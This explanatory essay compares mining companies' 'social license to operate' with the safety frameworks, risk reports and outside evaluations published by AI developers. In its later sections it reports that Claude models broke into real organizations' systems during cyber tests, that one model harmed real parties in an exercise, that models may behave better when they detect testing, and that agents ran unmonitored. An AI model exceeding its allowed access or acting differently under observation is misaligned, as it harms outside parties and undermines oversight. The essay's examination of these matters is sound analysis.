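On January 25, 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron ore mine collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil. The mud killed 270 people, many of them workers in the mine's canteen and offices just below the dam. The mine's owner, Vale, had hired the German inspection company TÜV SÜD, which certified the dam as stable four months before the collapse.

A certificate reduces a complicated judgment to a yes or no. Engineers express a dam's stability as a safety factor, which is its strength divided by the load on it, so a dam with a factor of 1 is about to fail. TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated a factor of 1.09 for one way the dam might fail, but many specialists recommend at least 1.3. A resident who heard only that the dam had passed would not have known how narrow the margin was. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later accused Vale of manipulating its dam safety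 audits and misleading investors, and Vale paid $55.9 million to settle in 2023.

After the collapse, people living below other dams had good reason to doubt the certificates for those dams. Two weeks later, the authorities evacuated several hundred people near another Vale dam, at Barão de Cocais, because an engineering firm had refused to certify it. The refusal suggested that auditors were being more careful, but it is unlikely to have reassured the people who had to leave their homes.

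Investors asked for better information. In 2019 a group led by the Church of England Pensions Board and the ethics council of Sweden's public pension funds wrote to more than 700 mining companies and asked them to publish details of every waste dam. In August 2020 the UN Environment Programme, an investors' association and the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), an industry body, launched the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management. (Tailings are the wet waste left after a company extracts the metal from its ore.) Companies that adopt the standard must:

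- make a named senior executive answerable for the safety of their dams;
- have independent reviewers check the design and condition of each dam;
- involve the people at risk in planning for emergencies;
- publish information about each dam, including how much harm its failure could do.

ICMM's members promised to meet the standard by August 2023 at the dams whose failure would do the most harm, and by August 2025 at the rest. The standard is voluntary for other companies unless a government, lender or investor requires it.

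There is little evidence on whether safety standards and disclosure have made people more willing to live near waste dams. Companies report how many of their dams conform to the standards, but this does not measure what the neighbors think. To find out, researchers would need to survey people downstream before and after a company published its safety information, and preferably also survey people near similar dams whose owners had published nothing.

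Research on trust gives some reasons to expect a benefit from the standard, because it opens companies' records and commits them to lasting policies. But some disclosures will alarm people. A family might learn that the dam above their house is in the "extreme" category, which describes how many people a collapse could kill rather than how likely a collapse is. The company would have to explain that difference to people who may not believe it.

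## Is the social license a real constraint on companies or a way of managing opposition?

Chemical companies may have protected their reputations through Responsible Care without polluting any less. Critics suspect that mining companies similarly talk about a social license to keep opponents quiet while they build what they had already planned. Other critics, mostly in business and law, object instead that the idea gives activists power over companies that have broken no law. Both complaints can be true of the same dispute. Breakey (2023), in *The Social Licence to Operate*, points out that a company can use the term to improve its image while protesters use it to demand that the company leave.

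### Whose risk?

Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, argue that mining companies took up the social license as a defense when they feared for their survival. They reread *Breaking New Ground*, a 2002 report on mining and sustainable development, which described an industry that had lost public trust and faced organized opponents. They give the term some credit for getting the industry to talk about social issues, but they argue that it offers no plan for development that companies and communities would work out together. A company can therefore track whether its neighbors are likely to cause trouble without asking whether the mine has made them better off.

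Kemp, Worden and Owen (2016) argue in *Differentiated social risk* that mining companies confuse risk to people with risk to projects. Suppose the copper company could move its waste dam away from the village for $40 million. If it doesn't, the villagers may block the road for four weeks, at a cost of $20 million a week, the figure that several of Franks and colleagues' interviewees gave for a major mine. If managers put the chance of a blockade at 60%, the expected cost is 0.6 × $80 million = $48 million, so they move the dam. If they put the chance at 30%, the expected cost is $24 million, so they leave the dam where it is.

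Villagers who are poor, divided or frightened are less likely to block a road, even when their houses are in the same danger. Deciding based on whether people protest therefore gives the least protection to those who may need it most.

One reply is that the dam does move in the first case, which makes the families below it safer whatever the managers' motives. Breakey accepts that even a company that only wants to avoid trouble may behave better as a result, but considers this a very low standard. Such a company can do without a social license as long as the lack of one isn't obvious enough to cost it money.

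### Approval and consent

Parsons, Lacey and Moffat (2014), in *Maintaining legitimacy of a contested practice*, asked 16 people in the Australian mining industry what they understood by a social license. They describe the interviewees as managers, although only nine spoke for mining companies and the other seven spoke for industry associations and a consulting firm. They had already published long extracts from the interviews in *Exploring the concept of a Social Licence to Operate* (Lacey, Parsons and Moffat, 2012).

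Most interviewees preferred the terms approval, acceptance or support, and some set a fairly low standard for it. One described a "tacit approval" in which people see the logic of a mine and don't wave placards. Another reasoned that the company had a license because it had been there for 15 years and "the gates are still open". A third wondered whether indifference counts as support.

They disagreed about consent. One said the company would not go ahead without the consent and support of local communities. Another found the word "kind of strong" and associated it with the conditions a regulator imposes, and a third said consent comes from the government. Residents had asked one person's company whether they could tell it to leave if a study found too many social impacts. The answer was "no not necessarily", though the company would have to work harder on their concerns. Those residents could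 influence how the company mined but couldn't count on stopping it.

Parsons and colleagues conclude that the social license could shift power toward communities, but the industry's need to defend mining limits the shift. They describe pressures to keep the issue local, avoid regulation, marginalize dissent and protect companies' reputations. The interview extracts best support the first two. Interviewees generally ranked a mine's neighbors above distant campaigners, and one said government should "stay right out of it". The interviewees' unease about consent also fits a point Owen and Kemp (2014) make about free, prior and informed consent. That standard came from outside the mining industry, so companies have less freedom to define it than to define the social license, a metaphor they helped to popularize.

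The interviews also contain evidence that the social license is a real constraint. Every interviewee thought it was useful and important, and three said that communities were learning how much power they had. One said that the company's managers knew they would get no government approvals without a social license. But people whose job is community relations have good reason to say this, and the researchers left three interviews with community and government representatives out of the analysis.

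### A river in Mongolia

A vague idea can also make harm harder to see. Meesters and Behagel (2017), in *The Social Licence to Operate*, studied the Oyu Tolgoi mine in Mongolia, whose developers diverted the Undai river. They found that the diversion and the changes around it harmed herders' livelihoods and sense of who they were, while "neutralising discourses" hid the damage. Neutralizing a harm here means describing it so that it no longer seems to need a response. For example, a company might call a diverted river "relocated", or list the new jobs beside the lost pasture as though the jobs made up for the loss.

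Nobody has settled what a social license requires, so a company can claim to be earning one while the harm continues. If a permit set a minimum flow for the river, herders could at least check whether it was met. But this is a single case, and the developers might have diverted the river and described the diversion just as soothingly even if the term "social license" had never been coined. Meesters and Behagel ask for more honest dealings with communities, including recognition of harm, which a company could offer while still using the term.

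### The colonial argument

Murrey, Jackson and Volonterio argue that the social license continues colonial relations because it lets outsiders decide what is up for discussion. A community may discuss jobs, payments and truck routes, but everyone involved assumes that the land will be mined. On this view, asking people what would make a mine acceptable excludes those who want a future without one.

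Murrey and colleagues reviewed nine influential works on the social license and looked for ties between researchers and companies. A coal seam gas company funded Moffat and Zhang's 2014 study of trust, helped develop the questionnaire and provided the database of people to survey. Boutilier based a widely read guide to the social license on events that extractive companies or their financiers at least partly sponsored. They also found that writers tended to assume that communities want economic development, and that some dismissed formal consent as unworkable on the grounds that communities are too divided.

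The funding is a good reason to want independent tests of Moffat and Zhang's model, though it doesn't show that the model is wrong. The review also has a selection problem, because Murrey and colleagues chose some works for being written by key figures, and they defined key figures to include people with strong industry connections. It is therefore unsurprising that they found such connections among the nine, and this is weak evidence of how common the connections are in the rest of the research.

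Murrey and colleagues also describe the changes companies make under pressure as a "performative tweaking" of projects that leaves extraction in place. This fits a mine that adds a clinic, but not Esquel, where the mine was never built. It also barely accounts for communities that bargain deliberately. O'Faircheallaigh and Babidge interpret the Atacama agreements as one part of a longer indigenous strategy, which is at least as plausible as the view that the communities were deceived.

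### A veto with no rules

Critics on the other side think that communities and campaigners have too much power. Dwight Newman made a typical complaint, that the idea was becoming a new source of power for activists, and Breakey sets out the reasons behind it. A company that borrows a billion dollars to build a mine needs to know in advance what will be required of it, as it does with a permit. A social license lets people change the terms after the company has spent the money, without having to explain themselves, consider new evidence or even come to a meeting.

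Opponents of a project may be badly informed or selfish, or a noisy minority with friends in the media may speak for everyone else. Campaign groups have interests of their own, such as raising funds. Earning a social license is also harder for new industries, which people question more closely than those they grew up beside, and for small firms, which can't afford the staff to answer people's questions.

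When the Australian Stock Exchange proposed to mention the social license in its corporate governance guidelines, some executives called it "politically correct nonsense" and had it removed. *Countering corporate power through social control* (Haines, Bice and colleagues, 2022) reports this episode in a study of a dispute over coal seam gas in New South Wales, based on 34 interviews with 41 people, including landholders, activists, regulators and company staff. Opponents there put "no social licence" on placards. One interviewee called the term "a political weapon", and others compared its use to guerrilla warfare.

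"Veto" is still too strong a word. Protesters cannot cancel a permit, and 35 of the 50 serious conflicts that Franks and colleagues analyzed did not end with the project suspended or abandoned. The appeal to the rule of law also depends on the law working. One landholder told Haines and colleagues that "if the laws were good, we wouldn't need a social licence". Breakey argues more generally that companies sometimes capture their regulators and can usually afford more lawyers than their neighbors can. As a modest remedy, Breakey proposes that when an industry has plausibly lost its social license, an elected government should at least look closely at its standards and conduct. This would return the decision to officials whom voters can remove.

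The complaint that community membership is unsettled is fair, but companies can exploit that uncertainty. In New South Wales, the gas company's early consultations were open only to landowners on whose property it wanted to drill. One interviewee counted four farmers. A neighbor could be excluded even if her house was closer to the well than the landowner's. People who complained might be told they were not really part of the community. Those who worried about the Barrier Reef risked being thought disloyal to local families.

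The state government benefited too. It had already given the company legal permission to explore, and interviewees thought that by asking whether the company had a social license, officials could treat any protest as the company's problem.

### When does acceptance carry moral weight?

Much of this debate is about how much public acceptance should matter. In *The Normativity of Social Licence*, Tim Dare argues that both supporters and critics move too easily from the fact that people accept a project to the claim that a company ought to have their acceptance. Calling acceptance a license doesn't support that claim, because a social license is a metaphor and, unlike a driver's license, isn't required by law.

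Demuijnck and Fasterling (2016), in *The Social License to Operate*, look for the missing reason in contractarianism, theories that base legitimacy on actual agreement or on the agreement reasonable people would give. They define a social license as a contractarian basis for the legitimacy of a company's specific activity or project. Applied to the copper mine, this view would give moral weight to an agreement that villagers made freely and knowing the facts, but little to one they made out of fear or because nobody had told them about the waste dam.

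This also helps with refusals. A family that would live below the dam has an objection that the company must answer, whereas someone who just dislikes the manager's accent does not. But someone has to decide which objections are reasonable, and a company could persuade itself that the villagers would agree if they understood the engineering, then carry on as though they had. Murrey and colleagues object that a similar theory, by Lacey and Lamont, treats everyone as a party to a negotiation, although some people do not think of their land as something to negotiate over.

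Breakey and colleagues set a higher standard in a 2025 paper that Glückler and Gutiérrez cite. They argue that an operation must be respected, supported or trusted to have social legitimacy, and that tolerance is not enough. A mine that people merely put up with, the second of Thomson and Boutilier's four levels, would not have earned a social license by this standard. The operation whose manager cited its open gates as evidence would not have earned one either. This standard makes it harder to mistake resignation for approval, but many ordinary businesses would probably fail it. Few people respect, support or trust their local waste incinerator, but those who don't may still think it should stay open.

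Glückler and Gutiérrez would not leave the judgment to either side alone. They treat a social license as an institution that several parties make together, so the company cannot award itself one, and the community must also recognize some of the company's expectations as legitimate. This partly answers the complaint that residents never have to negotiate, but it doesn't make the parties equal. Glückler and Gutiérrez note that a community usually starts with many different expectations, while the company mostly has one, to operate without interference. The proposal works best where a bargain is possible. If residents don't want a mine on any terms, the parties cannot build a shared arrangement, and someone still has to decide whether the residents' refusal should be final.

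Vanclay would let the people affected decide whether a social license exists, which makes the term useful to them and hard for a company to abuse. But this approach doesn't settle whether a license exists when a village is split on the question.

Governments could help with that by setting rules for who takes part and how. A summary from NEMO's *What is the value of the social license to operate concept* reports that Meesters and four colleagues think the social license can make industrial projects more legitimate only if governments intervene. They want officials to set up open-ended discussions that cover whether society needs the material at all. Several of the Australian interviewees wanted government to keep out, which would leave companies with more say over whom to consult and about what.

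### How to recognize a constraint

A company's statement that it values its social license is weak evidence that the license constrains it, because the company would probably say so either way. What the company gave up is better evidence. A social license has constrained a company if the company had permission for a plan, or a good chance of getting it, but changed or dropped the plan because the people affected would not accept it.

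The change has to address what people objected to. Moving the copper mine's waste dam would count, but donating a microwave for a staff kitchen, as the gas company did in one New South Wales town, would not, and opponents there called it a bribe. The company also has to act before a court orders it to, because after that it is obeying the law. Glückler and Gutiérrez similarly argue that only the legal license is involved if officials impose all the penalties and show no sign of responding to public discontent. Finally, there should be no simpler explanation for the change, such as a fall in the price of copper.

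Here is how some of the best-known cases do on this test.

| Case | What the company changed | Did a social license constrain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Esquel, Argentina | Gave up the mine after a vote with no legal force | Yes |
| Quellaveco, Peru | Found other sources of water and promised to restore the river, as part of a costly redesign | Probably, though not every added cost need have come from local objections |
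| Vedanta's bauxite mine, India | Gave up the mine after 12 village councils rejected it | Not by itself; the Supreme Court had made the councils' support a legal condition |
| Salar de Atacama, Chile | Agreed to payments and joint monitoring | Partly; talks began only after the environmental agency had rejected the project |
| Juukan Gorge, Australia | Nothing before the blast; three executives left afterward | Not when it mattered |

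The clearest example comes from outside mining. Ontario Power Generation gave up its waste site near Lake Huron without a blockade because it had promised to accept the Saugeen Ojibway Nation's decision.

These cases show that a social license is more than public relations, since companies have abandoned or redesigned very expensive projects that their neighbors opposed. But Owen and Kemp seem to be right about why. In most of these cases, people could impose heavy costs or delays, or get officials to do so. At pulp mills in company towns, where neighbors depended on the mill and had no such power, managers did far less. A social license therefore constrains companies in some places and hardly at all in others, depending more on the costs and delays people can impose than on how much harm they face.

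Nobody knows how often the social license constrains companies. The share of projects that Franks and colleagues found suspended or abandoned may be far higher than the share for mining as a whole, since most mines never have a conflict as large as the ones they studied.

Focusing on famous conflicts also overlooks the cases where a company backs away early. In New South Wales, the gas company's negotiators believed they had a legal right to enter farmers' land but "never tested it" because they expected anger and long court disputes. They said the company did not drill where it was unwelcome. A farmer could therefore keep a well off her own land, and no one would have recorded her refusal as a canceled project. But she could not stop the company from looking for willing neighbors and drilling on their land instead.

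According to Glückler and Gutiérrez, the engineering consultancy WSP sees little evidence that the social license has influenced project planning in ways that take real account of communities' views. Some of that evidence may be in company files, as were the alternative pit designs for Juukan Gorge, which became public only at the parliamentary inquiry. To measure how much the social license constrains companies, researchers would have to pick a sample of projects before any conflict began, list the designs each company considered, and record which ones it dropped, when and why. They would need the companies' cooperation, which a company should be willing to give if it believes its neighbors can change its plans.

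## Do AI developers use safety documents to win legitimacy?

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish a great deal about how dangerous those models might be. They began before any law required it, so they presumably expected to gain something. They may have wanted help deciding what was safe to release, or wanted governments and the public to let them keep building the models.

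### Four kinds of document

Suppose a developer with a frontier safety framework is about to train a new model. The framework sets out which dangerous abilities the developer will test for and what it will do if it finds one. When it releases the model, the developer publishes a system card with the test results and a description of the safeguards. A few months later it may publish a risk report on how much danger all its current models pose. It may also write a safety case for a particular use of the model.

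The developer writes all four, but they differ in other ways.

| Document | Who checks it | Whom it addresses | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety framework | Outside researchers, who score the published text, and regulators in some places | Staff, governments and other developers | Only if the developer has promised to stop, and most leave themselves a choice |
| System card | Often nobody, though outside testers may supply some results | Customers, researchers and journalists | No, since it comes out with the model, but a bad test result could |
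| Risk report | At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, internal reviewers and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | The public, with a fuller private version for reviewers | Rarely, since it mostly covers models already in use |
| Safety case | Whoever the developer or a regulator appoints | The people deciding whether to release the model | Yes, if they make the release depend on it |

A safety framework ideally contains rules that pair a warning level with a required safeguard. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, call this an "if-then" relationship. For example, a developer might decide that if a model helps biology students plan a dangerous experiment much better than a search engine does, its filters must block 99% of such requests. If they block only 90%, the developer holds the model back until the filters improve.

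Anthropic published its first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as a trial in October 2025. It put the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 is more ambitious and comes close to being a safety case. Its section on misalignment (models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims, two of which are each divided into four smaller claims.

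According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for AI typically argue that a model is incapable of serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. Anthropic makes all three arguments. It claims that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", that it is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it had missed such misalignment.

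Readers can interpret those phrases very differently. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60% would put the chance that a model has such a flaw and the safeguards fail to contain it at 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.4%. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 5%, and agrees on the 60%, would get 2%, five times as much, and both could call the risk low. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra complains that AI companies do not make structured, standardized claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's claims are structured, but it is hard to see what, short of a disaster, would prove "very unlikely" wrong.

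### Permission or precaution

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it opened itself to evaluators because "we want to be publicly accountable for the decisions we're making". Bowman and colleagues described the pilot report more modestly, as practice for obligations the company might later take on under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the company can raise the standard for the whole industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, which he calls a "race to the top".

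One reading of these statements is that the documents are tools for managing risk. Writing down a threshold makes engineers decide what would worry them before a deadline is close, and writing a risk report makes somebody look for gaps. The other reading is that the documents secure permission to continue. A government that has read 186 pages of careful argument may feel less need to intervene, whether or not the argument changed anything the company did.

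Accountability fits both readings, since a company can explain itself to the public sincerely and still hope that the public will then accept what it does. The developer's conduct is better evidence than its stated purpose, as it was for mining companies that said they valued their social license. Four things would count in favor of the first reading:

- the developer delays or cancels a release because of what it found;
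- it keeps to a threshold once a model reaches it, instead of moving the threshold;
- it publishes findings that hurt it;
- outsiders with access to the evidence can contradict it in public.

None of these is conclusive. Slovic's participants cared a great deal about honesty, so a company that only wanted approval might still admit small faults. It would be less likely to admit large ones, or to give an outsider the power to expose them.

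### Promises that are hard to break

A developer can easily follow its safety framework if the framework requires very little. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

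They also calculated what a company would score if it copied whichever of the 12 did best on each criterion. Suppose one company scores 80% on audits and 10% on thresholds, and another scores the reverse. Each averages 45%, but a company that copied the first's audits and the second's thresholds would score 80%. For the real frameworks, this "peer ceiling" was 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
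|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: what safeguards the company will use | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: which risks it looks for | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation: how much risk is too much | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance. The median score for having a risk officer was zero, and seven of the 12 companies also scored zero for internal audit. This is awkward for the companies because they could appoint a risk officer now, even though nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks from AI.

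The frameworks' wording was weakest where it might stop a company. Most developers wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Several measured their risk against their competitors', so a developer can release a dangerous model once a rival has released a similar one.

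Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for a company's own thinking than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account. That conclusion supports the first reading, though it is generous. Vague wording may reflect honest uncertainty about a new technology, but a company would also choose it to reassure people without committing itself.

The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a careful company with a short framework would score badly. The benchmark also came from an earlier paper led by one of the same researchers, and other experts might weight the criteria differently. Still, the low scores on straightforward criteria like audits don't depend much on the weighting.

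Another study compared AI companies' promises with evidence of what they did. In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded 15 companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on AI, four of them under the heading of public trust. Apple signed in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders try to make its models misbehave. They gave a company a point for each indicator that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met.

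The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. They averaged 17% there, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so some of these companies may have had excellent security but kept the details private to avoid helping thieves. Others hardly build models of their own and had few weights to protect. The study therefore measures disclosure better than conduct. Wang and colleagues' more damaging criticism is that nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments. Even a perfect score would not show that a company had changed its behavior because of its promise, and researchers had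 the same difficulty with Responsible Care.

### Delays and moving thresholds

There is some evidence that developers slow down for safety. Cotra notes that after models misbehaved in a series of incidents in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Amodei also points to Anthropic's delay of its Mythos model and to the strict filters on its models' answers about biology, which he says were costly.

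He was replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had listed the ways he thought Anthropic was failing to live up to its principles. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and accepts that the company's safety measures cost it a substantial amount, but suspects that in several cases other considerations left it no choice. The reason for a delay is usually hard to judge, because a developer might hold a model back because it is dangerous or because it lacks the computers to run it. Delays would be more convincing if developers said beforehand which test result would cause one, as a good framework would require.

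If a developer raises a safety threshold just as its models approach it, the public will wonder about the timing, even though the developer may have learned that the higher threshold is safe. Anthropic's August report describes changes to its framework since the last report, including updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and AI that helps to develop new biological and chemical weapons.

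An update can make a threshold stricter, and listing the changes is better than making them quietly, as Stelling and colleagues found some companies had done. But the timing of an update also matters. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

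The third version of the policy made a larger change. According to Calvin, Anthropic gave up its commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not provide enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. It also follows from his idea of a race to the top, since he believes Anthropic has far more influence on the industry when its models are among the best.

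That argument may be correct, but it makes Anthropic's commitments hard to test. If staying at the front of AI development is a safety measure, almost any decision to continue can count as responsible. The promise to stop even if competitors continued was also the part of the framework that could have hurt the company most, and its withdrawal is some of the best evidence for the second reading.

### Publishing bad news

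Anthropic has published unfavorable findings about itself. In its August report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to a guide for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that watch for misuse. It kept its rating for automated research at "low" but expressed less confidence in it, partly because its models now did too well on its best tests for those tests to show the limits of their abilities. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes other admissions, including a case in which agents ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

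Outside attention seems to have led to at least one finding. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. It had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident, from January.

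Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the search found no other cases as serious. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August because it was preparing to show its records to somebody else, though it might have found it eventually without that.

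Sometimes an outside body publishes before the developer does. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on its tests of Claude Mythos 5. It had given the model a hacking exercise with internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. In October Anthropic published its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside an independent report.

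The company had been less forthcoming with politicians. According to Calvin, it told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked this back. Amodei agrees that the company could have handled the letter better. The published investigations support the first reading, but the letter supports the second, because an organization that mainly wanted to learn from the incidents would have had little reason to play them down.

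### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and it tends to agree with the company's conclusion but find the argument for it inadequate.

In May 2026, for example, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February claim that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey's sample was too small and its answer options too coarse to be very informative, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

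The model turned out to be safe enough, but the people who released it had not shown before the release that it would be. Similarly, a village's dam can still be standing after a year even if the engineer's calculations contained mistakes.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's October assessment of that section of the August report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards or Anthropic's training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

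Models are quickly becoming more capable, so a developer that relies on their weakness for reassurance will soon need better arguments. The verdict also came three months after the July date to which the risk estimate applied, so it could not have affected the decision to use those models.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither. After hearing its comments, the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

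METR's criticism has led Anthropic to revise its documents. While METR (2026) was reviewing the company's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March, it received a second version and expected the public one to be revised too. After the May review, it expected the February risk report to be revised as well. Correcting a report is worthwhile, but it demands much less of a company than withdrawing a model.

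### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers used to invite outside testers mainly to examine finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this is too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before customers get it, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. A model may also behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Apollo, a safety lab, had an interest in this conclusion because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its reasons are good.

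In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can still require some redactions. In November OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

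The first results from Anthropic came out on November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

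Anthropic redacted nothing while it held a veto but a great deal after giving it up, most likely because METR had by then seen many more secrets. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is also plausible, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research would make the race more dangerous as well as lose the company its lead. But the redactions mean readers must trust METR instead of Anthropic, without seeing much of the evidence that either relied on.

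METR nevertheless showed that the public had received a more reassuring account than METR had. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report described AI as speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and said it "seems plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR worked out that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

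Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges adds that METR is too small and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

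METR's published criticism is a reasonable answer to the charge that it stays quiet out of friendship. The objection that it lacks authority is stronger. METR can tell the public that a model is dangerous, which would embarrass Anthropic, but it can't order the company to switch the model off. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank supervisor works for a government agency, and the bank can't ask the supervisor to leave. In Slovic's study, no good news raised trust more than a local board's authority to close the nuclear plant.

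Anthropic's framework also lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, ask for an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz found that it had not asked for one in August. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Six people working in Anthropic's office can see a great deal, but if another team could not repeat their tests, the public would have to take their word for the results.

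### The September accord

In September 2026 President Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with AI developers. Anthropic signed it and says it includes a pledge to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The company cited the accord when it announced METR's access the following month, although Amodei had already independently committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators.

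The pledge partly fixes the main fault that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments, since an auditor could at least check whether a company had kept it. They also recommended that any such commitment specify what evidence would satisfy it, and a promise to "partner" with an evaluator is much less specific than that. A developer could keep it by hiring a firm for a week to look at one product, or by giving a team unrestricted access to its building for a year.

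A company that breaks a voluntary pledge faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. It may still gain from signing, because a government that has just announced an agreement has less reason to pass a law. Mark Goyder made a similar case to British businesses in 1993. Calvin notes that after the accord, Anthropic said "you can't do safety from second place", which suggests that the company did not expect the pledge to slow it down.

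### When publication becomes a legal duty

Several governments have since made some of these documents compulsory. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice and giving its framework to the EU's AI Office. Three American states go further by requiring publication or outside audits.

| Law | In force | What it requires of large developers |
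|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework, covering internal use of models too; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

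When the law requires a developer to publish a safety framework, the framework is part of its legal license, and having one no longer reveals anything about the developer's motives. Actions that go beyond the law are more informative. The best evidence that pulp mills cared about their neighbors, for example, was their spending on odor control that no permit required. An AI developer might similarly admit evaluators without being legally required to, or promise to stop at a specific threshold when it could have left the threshold vague.

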